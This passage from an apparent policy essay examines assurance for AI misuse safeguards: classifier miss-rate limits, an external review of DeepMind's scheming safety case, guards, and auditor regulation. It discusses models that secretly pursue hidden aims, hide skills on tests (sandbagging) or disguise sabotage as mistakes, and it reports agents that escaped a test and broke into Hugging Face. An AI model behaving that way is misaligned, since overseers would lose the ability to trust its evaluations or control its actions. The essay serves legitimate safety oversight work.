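| False alarms | At most 0.1% of ordinary conversations (80 flags allowed in 100,000) and 2% of ordinary chemistry questions (12 allowed in 1,000) |
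| Availability | Off or bypassed for at most one hour a month; the developer sends a harmful test request through the live service every hour |
| Response to alarms | A reviewer decides on each flagged account within an hour; the developer runs unannounced drills every month |
| New test | Every four months; before any change of classifier, threshold, main model or language; within a week of a report of a new kind of jailbreak |
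| Action on breach | Owner declares the classifiers impaired the same day; only vetted customers keep access; after 14 days without a repair, the developer withdraws the model |
| Extensions | Only the chief risk officer may grant one, and only once |
| Verification | An outside laboratory writes the test requests, keeps them secret, runs the test and reports to the board |

The recall test needs 5,000 requests. A classifier that misses 5% of one kind would pass the test for that kind less than 0.3% of the time. A classifier that misses only 1% of every kind would pass all ten tests about 98% of the time. The smallest possible test uses 104 requests of each kind and allows no misses, so the second classifier would almost never pass it.

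Some current safeguards would fail to meet the 5% limit. Google DeepMind's rolling-window probe missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, though it was tested on a different subject, cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers came close to that limit overall, so they might pass for some kinds of request and fail for others.

Developers would find the entry on breaches hardest to accept, because it sets a date for withdrawing a product. Without that entry, the owner could report a failed test every four months and nothing would change. Restricting access to vetted customers keeps the service running for some users during the repair, just as lowering the pressure kept the pipeline with the faulty valve running.

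### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer does not share. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

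*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case and noted their concerns separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then followed Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that could overturn a step in the argument. The case's author must answer each defeater or openly accept the risk it leaves. Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

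Many of the problems were in the safety case's terms and scope rather than its test results. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, so an inspector would not know exactly which system to test. It set no expiry date, even though its argument depends on the model lacking abilities, some of which developers deliberately improve.

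The reviewers then disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases the changes went through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide them.

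The CrowdStrike example is strong. The Knight Capital loss is smaller than the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it shows how such harm could happen but not that it would be severe. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were honest mistakes, and that colleagues might notice deliberate sabotage more easily. But a saboteur could make a change that looks like a mistake, and it is not obvious that this would require the stealth of the most skilled humans.

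The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without the dangerous skill fails the tests 95% of the time and a model with the skill fails 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely from the harmless model, and a reviewer who began with even odds can be 95% sure that the model lacks the skill. However, DeepMind had not shown that Gemini was performing as well as it could on the tests. If dangerous models often hid the skill and failed 60% of the time, the same reviewer could be only 61% sure.

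The review gives its verdicts in words because the reviewers thought numerical scores would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real deployment.

It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide anything. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing documents may exist. They also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who argue for their own product. Because Robin Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, the review is not an independent test of that method. A review by a second team using another method would show how much the findings depend on the reviewers.

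The work took about four person-months and covered only one round of questions. SecureBio, by comparison, had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra. A developer that wants this depth of review before each release would have to involve the reviewers long before the model is finished.

### Whether measurable limits can come first

Campos and colleagues want developers to set measurable thresholds now. Their best argument is that every developer already has a risk tolerance, whether or not it writes one down. A company that releases a model with a given set of safeguards has accepted the remaining risk, but outsiders cannot see how large that risk is. A written limit also lets outsiders see when a company relaxes it. For example, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's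 thresholds for hacking ability, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company removed the thresholds for that reason.

Stelling and colleagues add that when one company makes a commitment, that is evidence against another company's claim that it is impractical. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This argument does not support numerical limits on misuse safeguards, because there was no good practice to copy. The case for such limits has to be that developers already measure miss rates and refusal rates, and that biometric laboratories certify products by such figures.

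One objection to numerical limits is that they can look more scientific than they are. The 5% limit in the sample standard depends on a guess about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. If the guess is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the limit. A vague limit depends on the same guess but leaves it unstated. A developer can publish the guess with the numerical limit so that critics can dispute both.

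A more practical worry is that companies will weaken their limits under competition. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies that Stelling and colleagues scored both let the company consider its competitors' practices. Under its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them. A numerical limit does not prevent this, although a regulator could by setting the same limit for every company.

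### Black-box tests and guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, doubt that testing can be relied on so heavily. They have worked for decades on software for aircraft, nuclear plants and similar systems, and describe themselves as outsiders to AI. Engineers normally understand how such software works, but for a large neural network they must use black-box methods, such as red-teaming and random tests, which observe only inputs and outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods "deliver very low confidence".

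Bloomfield and Rushby's second argument is that safety is a property of a whole system in a particular setting. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a stated function in one of these. Engineers start with the operating environment and the hazards, derive requirements from them, and then check whether the software meets those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in that final check, and that the errors were in the requirements. For example, before the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, engineers had not properly accounted for the failure of a single sensor.

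The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for the test in which the agents escaped, so a certificate for those classifiers would have been irrelevant to the accident. The hazard came from the test environment and its connections.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple components that monitor a complicated one and keep it within safe limits. For example, nuclear reactor operators measure only a few temperatures, pressures and flows, and a protection system acts when one goes out of range. Engineers can assure a guard much more strongly than the component it monitors because the guard does much less. For an AI agent, a guard could be a network gate that allows connections only to five listed addresses. A verifier can read the gate's few rules and try every route around it.

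Bloomfield and Rushby say that assured guards work best when checking a result is simpler than producing it. Checking an internet address is simple, but judging whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon can be as hard as writing the page, and the component that makes this judgement is usually another neural network. A chatbot can therefore have strongly assured guards around its tools and accounts, but probably not around the meaning of what it writes, where testing is still the main evidence.

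How much confidence a test gives also depends on the claim being tested. Five thousand independent requests give good statistical evidence that a classifier meets a 5% limit on ten known kinds of request this month, but very little evidence that nobody will misuse the model next year. Bloomfield and Rushby call for theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which includes a model of attackers' patience, is an early attempt at such a theory.

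Expert reviewers prefer arguments based on a system's design to arguments based on probability. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not hold enough of the right material, and that argument is more convincing than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The nearest AI equivalent would be a model that never learned how to make a given weapon.

### Certifying the organisation

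Another approach is to certify how a company works. Auditors can already do this under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. One of the counter-cases by Barrett and colleagues partly supports this approach. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never rely on product tests alone, because a test shows how a product behaved on one occasion, while a good process makes it more likely that the next version will perform equally well. This matters for classifiers that developers retrain every few days.

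A company can hold a process certificate and still have a bad product. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer would confirm that the company had tested its classifier and that the right person had signed the report, even if the classifier missed 30% of harmful requests. In the offshore oil and gas industry, Key Programme 3 found safety barriers in poor condition despite compulsory verification.

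In the sample standard, the limits on misses and false alarms concern the product, while the entries on ownership, new tests and breaches concern the process. An auditor who found the process in order but a miss rate of 9% would still have to report a failure.

### Who should pay the auditor

Few participants in this debate argue for leaving the checks to developers. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded the non-profit AVERI to promote outside audits of leading developers and help write standards for them. After the incidents of July 2026, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) noted that the public knew of the hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. However, Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible.

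Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes a market for checking AI. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a plan in which the government decides what outcomes count as safe and licenses independent verification organisations. These compete for customers and check whether AI systems meet the standard. Developers join voluntarily, in return for a trusted certificate and greater legal certainty. The plan's main attraction is the expertise of private specialists, who can update their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

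Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such a market would reward leniency. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The agencies had government approval, as Fathom's verifiers would. They lost customers by being strict and suffered little at the time for being too generous. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government demands and to compete on speed and price. Some of the developers' customers might even prefer a lenient verifier, since most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

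Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to make verifiers improve. That objection seems too strong, because verifiers could compete on measured skill instead. A regulator could test each one on classifiers or models with planted faults, publish how many it found, and assign more work to the better ones. These tests would also shorten the delay Scholl describes between a verifier's mistake and its discovery. Rating agencies learned of their mistakes years later, and a verifier that passes a bad classifier may never learn of it, but a test with planted faults would reveal the mistake within weeks.

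AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. This should work well for losses common enough to price, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the insurer has no past claims to learn from and might go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

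The offshore scheme also lets operators choose and pay their verifiers, and it has lasted for three decades. But its regulator also inspects platforms itself, and operators must report certain failures by law. Scholl's criticism applies most strongly to schemes where the paid verifier's assessment is the only outside evidence. Even an honest verifier faces technical limits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

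### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets performance requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but no numerical minimums. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity once the duties for them apply. The provider must state the accuracy levels and the measures it used in the instructions for use. It must also have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Many providers may assess their own systems, while some need an outside body to do so. A classifier that protects a general chatbot would not normally fall under Article 15.

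Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties and can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code asks them to assign responsibility for systemic risks within the company and to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one. Each developer defines and must justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, and the code does not set a maximum miss rate.

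ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, is a technical report that gives information and guidance, so products cannot be certified against it. It sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it, and it discusses supervising an AI component with a simpler one, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It does not give failure bands for classifiers like those for safety integrity levels.

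California has the most detailed American rules on who may audit. Its earlier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines may also discourage precise commitments, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a promise to keep its miss rate below 1% than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

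On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a company to get an audit in order to do business, though an audit can reduce the company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of government-approved verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January and provides for working groups to help identify safety standards, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

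AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. From 2029 they must register with the state, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous twelve months. Nor may they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This presumably does not rule out an ordinary fee, since someone has to pay the auditor, so Scholl's main worry largely remains. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside the leading AI companies.

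President Trump announced on 29 September that technology leaders had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as voluntary. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Rule | Numerical minimum for a safeguard | Owner | Independent verification |
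|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None; the provider declares its own accuracy | Responsibilities of managers and staff | Only for some systems |
| EU code of practice | None; the developer sets acceptable risk | Responsibility for systemic risks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | None required | None required |
| California SB 53 | None; the developer writes its own framework | No named owner for each safeguard | No compulsory audit |
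| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None so far; working groups will discuss standards | Rules for auditors, not for barrier owners | Voluntary |
| White House accord | None reported | A board committee | An external auditor, by voluntary promise |

A developer could comply with every rule in the table without stating how many harmful requests its classifier may miss. The rules contain most of the other parts of a performance standard, but these are spread across several documents. A regulator that wanted to require a performance standard could ask each developer to add that limit and a barrier owner to its existing framework, then have a registered auditor check both.

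Some legislators want to make verification compulsory. AI Frontiers reports that the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it, so a judge could still ask whether the safeguard had worked.
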